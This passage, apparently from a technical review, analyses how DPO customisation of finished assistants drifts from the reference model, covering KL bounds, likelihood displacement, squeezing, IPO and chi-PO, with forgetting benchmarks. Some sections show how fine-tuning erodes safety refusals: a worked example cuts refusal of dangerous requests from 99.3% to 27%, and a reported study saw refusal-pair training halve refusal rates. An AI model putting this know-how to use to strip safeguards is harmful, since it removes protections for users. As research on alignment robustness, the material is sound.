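The reference model in customisation is a finished assistant, which has already been through preference training. Suppose that this earlier training also reached its optimum, starting from a model $\pi_0$ with reward $r_1$ and coefficient $\beta_1$. Then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta_1}$. Customising it with a new reward $r_2$ and coefficient $\beta_2$ multiplies in another exponential:

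$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right)=\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta_2}\Big[\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\,r_1+r_2\Big]\right)$$

Training $\pi_0$ once on a weighted sum of both rewards would give the same policy. The developer doesn't need to know $r_1$, since the assistant's probabilities already contain it. This is probably the best theoretical argument for using DPO to customise an aligned model.

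But the old reward is only one term in a sum, and a large enough new reward can outweigh it. Suppose $\pi_0$ is equally likely to refuse or comply with a dangerous request, and safety training gave refusal a reward advantage of 0.5 with $\beta_1=0.1$. The odds of refusal are then $e^5$ to 1, so the assistant refuses 99.3% of the time. A developer then customises the assistant to be friendlier, and the new reward happens to favour compliance by 0.3. With $\beta_2=0.1$, the exponent falls to $5-3=2$ and the assistant refuses 88% of the time. Halving $\beta_2$ to 0.05 halves the old reward's weight relative to the new one, so the exponent becomes $5-6=-1$ and the assistant refuses only 27% of the time.

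The effects of repeated customisation add up in the same way. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, two rounds on the same preference have the effect of one round with half the $\beta$.

Nobody knows whether a real assistant is the optimum for the reward its developers intended, but formally this hardly matters, because any model is the optimum for its own implicit reward, here $\beta_1\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_0)$. The sum therefore carries over whatever the earlier training produced, including its mistakes.

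Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Adapter*, start from the sum and work towards the policy. They define customisation as maximising $\lambda r_1+r_2$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the old reward counts, plus a bonus for keeping the policy varied (its entropy). Their $r_1$ is the complete reward behind the finished assistant $\pi_1$, so it includes the pull towards $\pi_0$. They work token by token, with $s$ for the text so far and $a$ for the next token, and their optimal policy is

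$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_1(a\mid s)^{\lambda\alpha_1/\tilde\alpha}\;e^{\hat Q(s,a)/\tilde\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\tilde\alpha$ are the entropy weights in the old and new training and correspond to $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The residual Q-function $\hat Q$ measures how the new reward changes the value of choosing a token, including its effect on the rest of the response.

When $\lambda=\tilde\alpha/\alpha_1$, the exponent on the old model is 1 and the formula has the DPO form. The two policies are the same if later tokens' rewards count as much as earlier ones. In that case, multiplying the token probabilities along a response cancels the intermediate $\hat Q$ terms and leaves $\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r_2(x,y)/\tilde\alpha}$ divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. This is DPO's optimum with $\beta=\tilde\alpha$, and the value of $\lambda$ matches the weight $\beta_2/\beta_1$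 found above.

Other exponents change the model even where there is no new preference. With an exponent of 0.5 and no new reward, the probabilities of A, B and C would move from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. An exponent above 1 would make the old model's most likely outputs even more likely. So DPO's exponent is the natural choice if the aim is to leave unrelated prompts alone.

Li and colleagues object that a KL penalty acts only on the training data, so it can't prevent forgetting on prompts outside that data. This seems right, but the objection is to DPO's training, not its target, since their target is the same as DPO's when the exponent is 1. If the dataset's prompts contain no mathematics, the RLHF objective doesn't determine what the policy does on mathematics, and applying the formula there assumes that training solves the optimisation problem for every prompt.

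### From KL divergence to benchmark scores

If the policy does stay close to the reference model on a benchmark, how much can its score change? The standard answer is Pinsker's inequality, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) lists among its technical tools. For a score between 0 and $B$, the average changes by at most $B\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. Accuracy scores each answer 0 or 1, so

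$$|\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. The inequality also holds for a whole benchmark, using the average divergence over its questions.

The square root comes from balancing two terms. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that an average reward changes by at most $\text{KL}/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $\lambda$ (unrelated to the weight in *Q-Adapter*), where $\sigma$ describes how widely the reward varies under the reference model. The bound is tightest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}/\sigma^2}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. For a right-or-wrong score, $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, which gives Pinsker's bound again.

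Because the bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence, guaranteeing a small loss requires a very small divergence. The divergence must be at most 0.005 nats to guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points, and at most 0.0002 nats for 1 point. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss.

The bound is a worst case, but a model near 50% accuracy can come close to it. A divergence of only 0.0201 nats is enough to lower accuracy from 50% to 40% if the whole change turns right answers into wrong ones. A model at 90% is safer, since 0.02 nats could lower its accuracy by at most about 6.5 points.

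It applies only if the divergence is measured on the benchmark's own prompts, not the customisation prompts, and the answers are sampled from the model's probabilities. Many evaluations take the most likely token instead, so a tiny shift in the probabilities can reverse an answer. For example, if a model gives the right option 51% and the wrong one 49%, swapping the two produces a divergence of only 0.0008 nats but makes the most likely answer wrong.

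### How far away the optimum can be

Without measuring anything, one can bound the optimum's divergence from the size of the rewards. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its KL penalty can't exceed the average reward it gained, and that gain is at most $R$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{R}{\beta}$$

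A different argument gives a better bound when $R/\beta$ is below 8. Write $s=1/\beta$ and let $s$ grow from zero, so that the penalty gradually weakens. The divergence grows at a rate of $s$ times the variance of the reward under the current optimum. A quantity confined to a range $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$, and adding up the growth gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{R^2}{8\beta^2}$$

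The table applies both bounds to the example, where $R=0.46$. The last column puts the smaller of the two into Pinsker's inequality.

| $\beta$ | Actual KL at the optimum | $R/\beta$ | $R^2/(8\beta^2)$ | Largest accuracy change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 9.2 | 10.6 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 4.6 | 2.6 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 23 points |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.46 | 0.026 | 11.5 points |
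| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.092 | 0.0011 | 2.3 points |

At $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, the theory guarantees nothing about accuracy, even though the preference is mild. Stronger preferences weaken the guarantee further. If 90% of readers prefer the best response to the worst, $R$ is 2.2, and even $\beta=1$ allows a change of 55 points. In the DSP dataset, a fixed rule makes the target role win every comparison. The Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap to represent a response that always wins, so neither bound applies to such data.

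A small $\beta$ also moves the optimum towards the policy that maximises reward alone. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) illustrates this for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown rewards.

In the example, this drift has a ceiling, so the actual KL barely rises between $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$. At most, the policy always gives A, which is $\ln(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ nats from the reference model. In general, the ceiling depends on how often the reference model already gives the best-rewarded responses. If the new preference is for concise answers, and 40% of the reference model's answers are concise and equally good, the ceiling is also 0.92 nats. If the preference is for verse, which the reference model writes once in 10,000 answers, the ceiling is 9.2 nats.

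### Intended change and forgetting

Most of the 0.71 nats of divergence in the example is intended. A developer who wants concise answers wants the distribution to change on prompts like this one, and a policy that stayed within 0.02 nats would hardly have learned the preference. A large divergence on customisation prompts is therefore not evidence of forgetting, and it would not make sense to choose $\beta$ to keep that divergence small.

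On prompts where the new reward scores all responses equally, the optimum equals the reference model, so any loss of ability on those prompts must come from training that did not reach the optimum. This reasoning is harder to apply when the preference concerns style and the style affects the quality of the answer.

A reference model might answer a mathematics problem with full working 80% of the time and with a bare result 20% of the time. If 90% of the worked answers and 50% of the bare ones are correct, its overall accuracy is 82%. The new reward is 0.23 for a bare result and −0.23 for a worked answer, whether or not the answer is correct. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives bare results 96% of the time, and its accuracy drops to about 52%.

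The reward was never higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in the same style, and accuracy within each style is unchanged. If the tester supplies the opening of a worked solution and lets the model continue, it should still be right about 90% of the time, assuming that openings don't differ in how often they lead to the right answer. In that sense the model has forgotten nothing, but a user who asks the question in the ordinary way now gets a wrong answer about half the time, and the model's benchmark score would fall by 30 points. Comparing accuracy separately for worked and bare answers, before and after customisation, would distinguish this side effect of the preference from a real loss of skill.

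## Why can DPO training drift further than the theory says?

The optimum in the last section depends on a reward for every response to every prompt. DPO trains on only a finite set of pairs, most of them labelled only once, and it adjusts weights that the model uses for all its answers. Minimising the loss under these conditions can move the policy much further from the reference model than $\beta$ suggests.

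### One loss value, many policies

In the running example, the loss on the pair A and B is about 0.489 whenever A is 100 times as likely as B, whatever happens to C:

| Policy | A (concise) | B (long-winded) | C (usual style) | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.943 | 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.71 |
| C keeps its old probability | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.200 | 0.51 |
| C takes almost everything | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 1.55 |

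The third policy gives a concise answer only once in 100 replies, so it has hardly learned the preference. If C stood for every response that appears in no pair, including nonsense, this policy could be useless and still have the same loss.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case with three equally likely responses, one of which the data never compare with the others. Infinitely many policies then minimise the loss. The paper gets a unique solution only by assuming that the data cover every response the policy can give. Its proof concerns a different loss, but DPO depends on the same ratio and has the same problem. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) cites a related finding by Xu and colleagues that the policies minimising PPO's loss are a subset of those minimising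 DPO's.

To see which of these policies training reaches, suppose first that the model is a lookup table with a separate adjustable score for each response. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The DPO gradient would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's alone. Starting from the reference model, training would give A, B and C probabilities of exactly 0.943, 0.009 and 0.047 when A becomes 100 times as likely as B, so gradient descent would supply the constraint that the loss lacks.

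A language model computes the scores of all responses from shared weights, so an update meant for A and B also changes the score of C, and can even make A less likely.

### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss falls as long as the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one, so both can become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Several groups had noticed it before and blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the responses, or the SFT stage before DPO.

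Razin and colleagues ruled out most of these as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. They trained each model with one epoch of SFT on the preferred words, then with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words. The table gives the chosen word's average probability at the start and after its largest fall during training.

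| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to lower-case versions of "yes" and versions with a space in front. In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they skipped the SFT stage, so the SFT stage isn't the cause either.

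Their explanation starts from the model's last layer. The network summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Every token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of $h$ and $W_v$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way.

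A one-dimensional example shows how this can favour the wrong word. Suppose each token's vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The direction from "Never" to "No" is then $1-2=-1$, which points away from negation. One step of unit size changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" goes from 17 to 46 times as likely as "Never", so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.644, even though the model now outputs "Yes" almost half the time.

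Real embeddings have many dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too. Razin and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and prove that the same geometry still matters. The more closely the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens align, the stronger the downward push on the chosen token's probability.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Adding up the hidden embeddings along the chosen response gives a vector $H_w$, and doing the same for the rejected response gives $H_l$. From these, Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

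$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with each group taken from a different part of the score's range. The probability of the chosen response always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these falls.

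*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If the chosen responses are typical of what the reference model writes, which is roughly the aim of running SFT on them first, their average log probability can't rise. The argument is valid under that condition, but a finite set of chosen responses need not be typical, and the low-scoring groups in the UltraFeedback results show that the fall is avoidable.

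In pairs with a high CHES score, the rejected response is often the longer one. Inner products between hidden embeddings in current models are almost always positive (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. A preference for concise answers produces pairs with longer rejected responses by design. The concise preference in P-Soups should therefore cause more displacement than its opposite, though UltraFeedback is a general dataset and the effect may differ on customisation data.

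### A safety dataset that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two finished assistants refuse more unsafe requests. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each assistant write two responses to each one. They ranked refusals above answers and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. The assistants already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

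After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the data favoured compliance over refusal, and there was no competing goal such as helpfulness. Lowering the probability of one refusal seems to have lowered the probability of refusals in general, including the preferred ones.

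The result matters for customisation because the starting models were finished assistants and the loss was ordinary DPO. It also shows that on-policy data, written by the model being trained, don't prevent displacement. Training on responses written by other models and labelled by people did not reduce refusals. The two datasets differ in more than authorship, so this doesn't prove that off-policy data are safer, but it fits the explanation that pairs with little contrast cause displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped in both cases.

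### Pushing down responses that are already unlikely

Besides similar pairs, another source of trouble is what Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect. DPO can lower the probability of every response except the one the model is already most confident in. They found this by studying learning dynamics, meaning how a training step on one example changes the model's other predictions.

The extra drift follows from how a softmax works. A gradient step that makes one response less likely lowers that response's score and raises the score of each other response in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last one is rejected. One step of unit size changes these to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely response gains ten percentage points, although the rejected response had only one to lose. Most of the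 gain comes from the two middle responses, even though neither was rejected.

In DPO, the chosen response's gradient has the opposite effect on the remaining scores. In the lookup table, the two effects cancelled exactly, so C's score didn't change. In text, they cancel only at the first token where the two responses differ. Every later token in the rejected response follows a beginning that the chosen response doesn't share, so nothing offsets the squeezing.

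Later papers mostly try to explain the squeezing effect or use it to motivate a fix. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) connects squeezing in models that handle both images and text with "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell are bad. The loss on such a pair is small, but its gradient may not be. This agrees with the earlier finding that a pair's weight falls slowly when $\beta$ is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the push against rejected responses makes errors grow fast. It treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. They overlap, but displacement refers to the probability that the chosen response loses, while squeezing describes where the probability goes.

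Customisation data probably contain many easy negatives. In the academy part of DSP, for example, the rejected responses include a poet's verses, which an ordinary assistant would almost never write in reply to a plain question. Making such verses even less likely is not useful and frees very little probability, but the update can still change the relative probabilities of ordinary answers.

Yan and colleagues offer another account of why DPO becomes unstable. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves and find

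$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

As the rejected response becomes rare, its gradient grows without limit (for $\beta$ below 1), while the chosen response's gradient shrinks to zero. They conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting chosen responses and only suppresses rejected ones.

Yan and colleagues illustrated this with a three-layer network that maps 4 prompts to 10 responses, of which four are chosen, four are rejected and two appear in no pair. The responses in the pairs started at a probability of 0.12 each. Over 2,000 epochs, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, and the two unseen responses gained the probability that the others lost. Yan and colleagues also lowered the starting probability to 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. The problem was mildest when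 both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, with the best response peaking at a probability of about 0.6.

The simulation is informative, but the gradient ratio explains less than it appears to. It measures the effect of adding a fixed amount of probability, which is a very large relative change for a very rare response. The gradients with respect to the two responses' log probabilities always have the same size and opposite signs. In the lookup table, the chosen response would never lose probability, however rare the rejected one became. The late decline must therefore come from the network's shared weights. Yan and colleagues also rely on this sharing when they point out that chosen and rejected responses often have many tokens and patterns in common.

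On-policy data could look safer in their simulation than in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where the model wrote two refusals that resembled each other. The simulated responses are arbitrary categories with no meaning or wording, so they can't resemble each other in that way.

### Labels that always agree

The loss reaches its minimum at a finite probability ratio between A and B only if readers sometimes disagree about which is better. When everyone prefers A, increasing the ratio of A's probability to B's always lowers the loss further. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then never produces B, whatever the value of $\beta$.

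Unanimous labels are common even when readers would disagree. If 80% of readers prefer A but the dataset contains only one judgment, the preference looks like 100% for one side. Even three judgments would all favour A 51% of the time. Preference datasets often have a single label for each pair, so the training algorithm treats nearly every preference as certain. Ordinary datasets reduce this effect a little, because a network can't fit each pair separately and similar pairs sometimes have opposite labels. DSP doesn't have this safeguard because its rule is fixed.

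RLHF faces the same problem in principle, because its reward model would need infinite rewards to fit such labels perfectly. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument and adds that DPO may converge to policies that always give the same response.

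$\beta$ still matters in a finite run because it determines how soon the updates shrink. When A is 100 times as likely as B, the weight on the pair is 0.39 with $\beta=0.1$ but 0.01 with $\beta=1$. A high $\beta$ therefore slows the drift, and stopping early limits it, although neither changes the policy that the loss would eventually produce.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument without a language model, using policies that chose among three actions. Their data contained one comparison for each pair of actions and ranked the three consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to always choosing the top-ranked action at every $\beta$ they tried.

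The paper reports a second experiment in which DPO also abandoned an action that had never won a comparison. This result is harder to interpret because the dataset printed in the paper compares only the other two actions, once in each direction. On those data, the DPO gradient for the third action's score is zero, so the printed dataset can't have produced the result.

Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). It limits how much a certain preference can count by using the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1, where RLHF and DPO use its log-odds. With $\rho$ again standing for the log ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss on a pair is proportional to

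$$\left(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This loss rises again if the margin exceeds its target. With $\beta=0.1$, the target for $\rho$ is 5, so in the example A should become 148 times as likely as B. With $\beta=1$, the target is 0.5, so A should become only 1.65 times as likely.

IPO prevents unlimited margins, but it sets only the ratio between A and B, so C remains free. The proof of infinitely many solutions described above is about IPO. Razin and colleagues also saw likelihood displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO. A bounded margin is therefore not enough to keep the policy near the reference model.

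### Responses that the data do not cover

Once a policy has moved away from the reference model, it gives responses that the dataset may contain little or no information about. If the implicit reward overrates some of those responses, training can favour them, lowering quality even as the loss improves. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call this overoptimisation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and cite several studies that observed it, including one by Rafailov and colleagues (2024). In the summarisation runs described earlier, $\beta=0.01$ led to a large KL divergence and worse summaries, which fits this pattern.

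Huang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting. A larger sample of the same kind cures overfitting, but it doesn't help much with responses that the sampling process rarely or never produces. They measure how well samples from the reference model cover a policy with the coefficient

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

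The coefficient equals 1 for the reference model, 2.2 for the RLHF optimum in the example, and 4.9 for the policy that almost always gives C. If the reference model answers in verse once in 10,000 replies, a policy that always does so has a coefficient of 10,000 but a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it understates how little information the data provide about such a policy.

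The best guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset require good coverage only of the policy one hopes to match. DPO's guarantee is weaker because the amount of data it needs depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, according to results that Huang and colleagues take from Zhu and colleagues (2023) and Song and colleagues (2024). In the running example, good data about A and B aren't enough if training could also arrive at a policy that mostly gives C, because no comparison would show that this was a mistake.

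Huang and colleagues propose to replace the KL penalty with one that includes the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself. The resulting method, $\chi$PO, changes one line of DPO. Where the DPO loss uses $\log z$ for the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\chi$PO uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and also clips extreme margins. For ratios well above 1, the first term dominates, so raising a response's probability much further requires a proportionally larger reward. If $R$ is the range of the rewards, the optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, up to a constant, where the KL penalty allows $e^{R/\beta}$. In the example, with $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 5.6 and 100. The rewards that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.94, 0.01 and 0.05 under the KL penalty give 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 under this one.

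Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO needs good coverage only of the policy one wants to match, and that the resulting model is never much worse than the reference model. Both guarantees concern average reward, but forgetting can affect behaviour that is rare or that the reward doesn't measure. The new penalty mainly limits how much a response can gain in probability. A response can still lose probability by a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$, as under the KL penalty, so a safety warning that appears in 1% of answers gets no direct protection.

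The proof also assumes that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. In DSP, other models wrote them, so the dataset may contain nothing that resembles the assistant's base response, the answer it would have given before customisation. The base response can then lose probability without any change in the loss. More pairs from the same source would not fix this. In RLHF, the KL penalty discourages shifts towards responses that the reference model rarely gives, even when no annotator has seen those responses.

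### Prompts that the data do not cover

The DPO loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset. If the model were a lookup table, training would leave its outputs on those prompts unchanged, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so every update affects them too.

For one small step of plain gradient descent on a pair, the change in the log probability of some response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ is approximately

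$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)\,\Big\langle\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x'),\;\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the margin on the training pair. The inner product is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* breaks down DPO updates on this principle, with one "updating" example and one "observing" example.

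Customisation also depends on this spillover. A developer who trains on 50,000 concise answers wants concise answers to new questions, and can expect them only because the same weights produce both. Those weights also determine how the model does arithmetic or responds to dangerous requests, and the loss does not separate wanted from unwanted spillover.

The reference model enters the formula only through $\rho$, which is computed on the training pair. The formula doesn't compare $\pi(y'\mid x')$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x')$ for an unrelated prompt $x'$, so it doesn't correct drift there. Raising $\beta$ helps indirectly, because updates on the training pairs fade earlier and the weights change less in total.

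Razin and colleagues provide some evidence of this spillover. They prove that adding pairs from other prompts can lower the probability of a chosen response, even when the preferences in those pairs are quite different. In their refusal experiment, refusals fell about as much on held-out prompts as on the training prompts. But the held-out prompts were also unsafe requests from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how far the damage extends to unrelated abilities, such as mathematics. Benchmark scores for those abilities can measure that.

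### The claim that a small loss keeps the model close

Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*, argue that DPO does control the distance from the old model. They train models that handle images and text on a series of tasks, and use the model from the previous task as the reference model each time. They present two lemmas, which together state that

$$\frac{(\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}})^2}{C_1}\;\le\;D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;C_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

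with constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The divergence here has its arguments in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. Truong and colleagues conclude that a small DPO loss ensures that the new model stays close to the old one.

The left-hand inequality implies the reverse. Training starts with zero divergence and a loss of $\log 2\approx0.693$. As the loss falls from there, the left-hand side grows, so the policy has to move further from the reference model. The right-hand inequality does support their conclusion, but for a small enough loss its upper bound falls below the left-hand side, so the two inequalities can't both hold with fixed constants.

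The table shows what happens in the running example when the loss does become small. It follows the lookup-table policy as A becomes more likely relative to B, with $\beta=0.1$.

| A is more likely than B by a factor of | DPO loss | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.489 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| $10^{6}$ | 0.224 | 0.91 | 6.0 |
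| $10^{12}$ | 0.061 | 0.92 | 12.9 |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.010 | 0.92 | 22.1 |

Truong and colleagues set $C_2=16/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of candidate responses that come from the old model. Even with an equal mix of old and new responses, a loss of 0.010 would limit the divergence to 0.64 nats, but the divergence in the example is 22.1 nats.

The proof of the upper limit contains two errors. First, it reverses Pinsker's inequality by inferring a small KL divergence from a small difference in probabilities. Second, it claims that $|2\eta-1|\le4\,|\eta-q|$, where $\eta$ is the true preference probability and $q$ is the model's prediction. This inequality fails when the model predicts preferences well. For example, if both probabilities are 0.9, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.

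The lower limit assumes that the reward varies smoothly between similar responses and that no response's probability changes by more than a constant factor between tasks. The proof also uses an inequality from probability theory "without a strict argument" that it applies to language models. It also assumes that the chosen responses are distributed much like the new policy's answers and the rejected ones much like the old policy's. The training data don't match this, because each chosen response is a benchmark's reference answer and each rejected one is a flawed alternative that another language model wrote. The lower limit is still right in direction without these assumptions, because the loss can't fall below 0.693 unless the policy moves.

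The experiments in *φ-DPO* are more favourable to DPO than the lemmas are. Truong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on five domains in turn, from satellite images to finance, and measured how much its accuracy on each domain changed between just after it learned that domain and the end of training. The average change was −14.97 points with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning (which trains small added matrices), −2.71 with distillation (which trains the new model to match the old one's probabilities), −1.33 with DPO and −0.37 with their own variant.

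However, their training objective adds an SFT loss to the DPO loss. The SFT term keeps raising the probability of the correct answers, which counteracts likelihood displacement, so the results don't show how DPO would do on its own. They also measure forgetting only on the domains learned during the experiment, not on the general abilities the model started with.

In the same experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 reduced the average drop in accuracy from 2.66 to 0.32 points, but accuracy just after learning each domain fell from 75.4% to 72.1%. This would be expected if a larger $\beta$ makes the updates fade sooner, before the loss is small.

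## How much is lost when DPO adapts a model to a new preference dataset?

Two research groups have customised finished assistants with plain DPO and then tested what the assistants could still do. Both used DPO as a baseline for their own methods, but these DPO results are the most direct evidence on forgetting under customisation. One group's models lost about a point on most tests, while the other's lost between 3 and 16 points, depending on the test. A third group studied whether a preference learned with DPO survives a second round of DPO on a different preference.

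### Ten customised versions of Phi-3-mini

Lee and colleagues started from Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter assistant already trained with SFT and a round of DPO for general preferences and safety. They trained ten customised versions, one for each of the six P-Soups styles and four DSP domains. To save memory they used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. They trained each version for one pass over its pairs in batches of 8, or about 6,000 steps. They don't report $\beta$, so we can't compare their setting with the 0.1 used in the original DPO experiments.

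The customisation worked. On held-out pairs, the trained models favoured the chosen response 93.2% of the time for P-Soups and 87.1% for DSP.

Lee and colleagues measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests on everyday physics (PIQA), social situations (SIQA), school science (ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA) and academic subjects (MMLU). The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across preference types in brackets.

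| Test | Before | After DPO on P-Soups | After DPO on DSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 78.0 | 77.0 (2.8) | 77.6 (0.6) |
| SIQA | 72.0 | 69.7 (0.1) | 70.2 (1.3) |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.9 | 81.6 (0.9) | 81.7 (1.1) |
| ScienceQA | 79.8 | 78.5 (2.1) | 78.5 (3.1) |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 47.7 | 49.2 (1.9) | 49.9 (3.0) |
| MMLU, social sciences | 62.7 | 65.7 (8.4) | 65.2 (9.2) |
| MMLU, humanities | 55.4 | 53.7 (2.5) | 54.1 (1.9) |
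| MMLU, other | 65.3 | 64.8 (5.5) | 66.3 (2.2) |

On the first four tests, all eight averages fell, but only by 1.1 points overall. Each test has more than 1,000 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about one point. The largest fall, on SIQA, is probably real, because it appears with both datasets and each average covers several separately trained models. But the spread of 0.1 for P-Soups on SIQA is hard to believe, because it would mean that six models with opposed preferences got almost the same number of questions right.

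Some MMLU averages rose after customisation. Training a model to write like a poet or a corporate manager can't have taught it much social science, so its earlier score probably understated what it knew, perhaps because of the way it answered multiple-choice questions.

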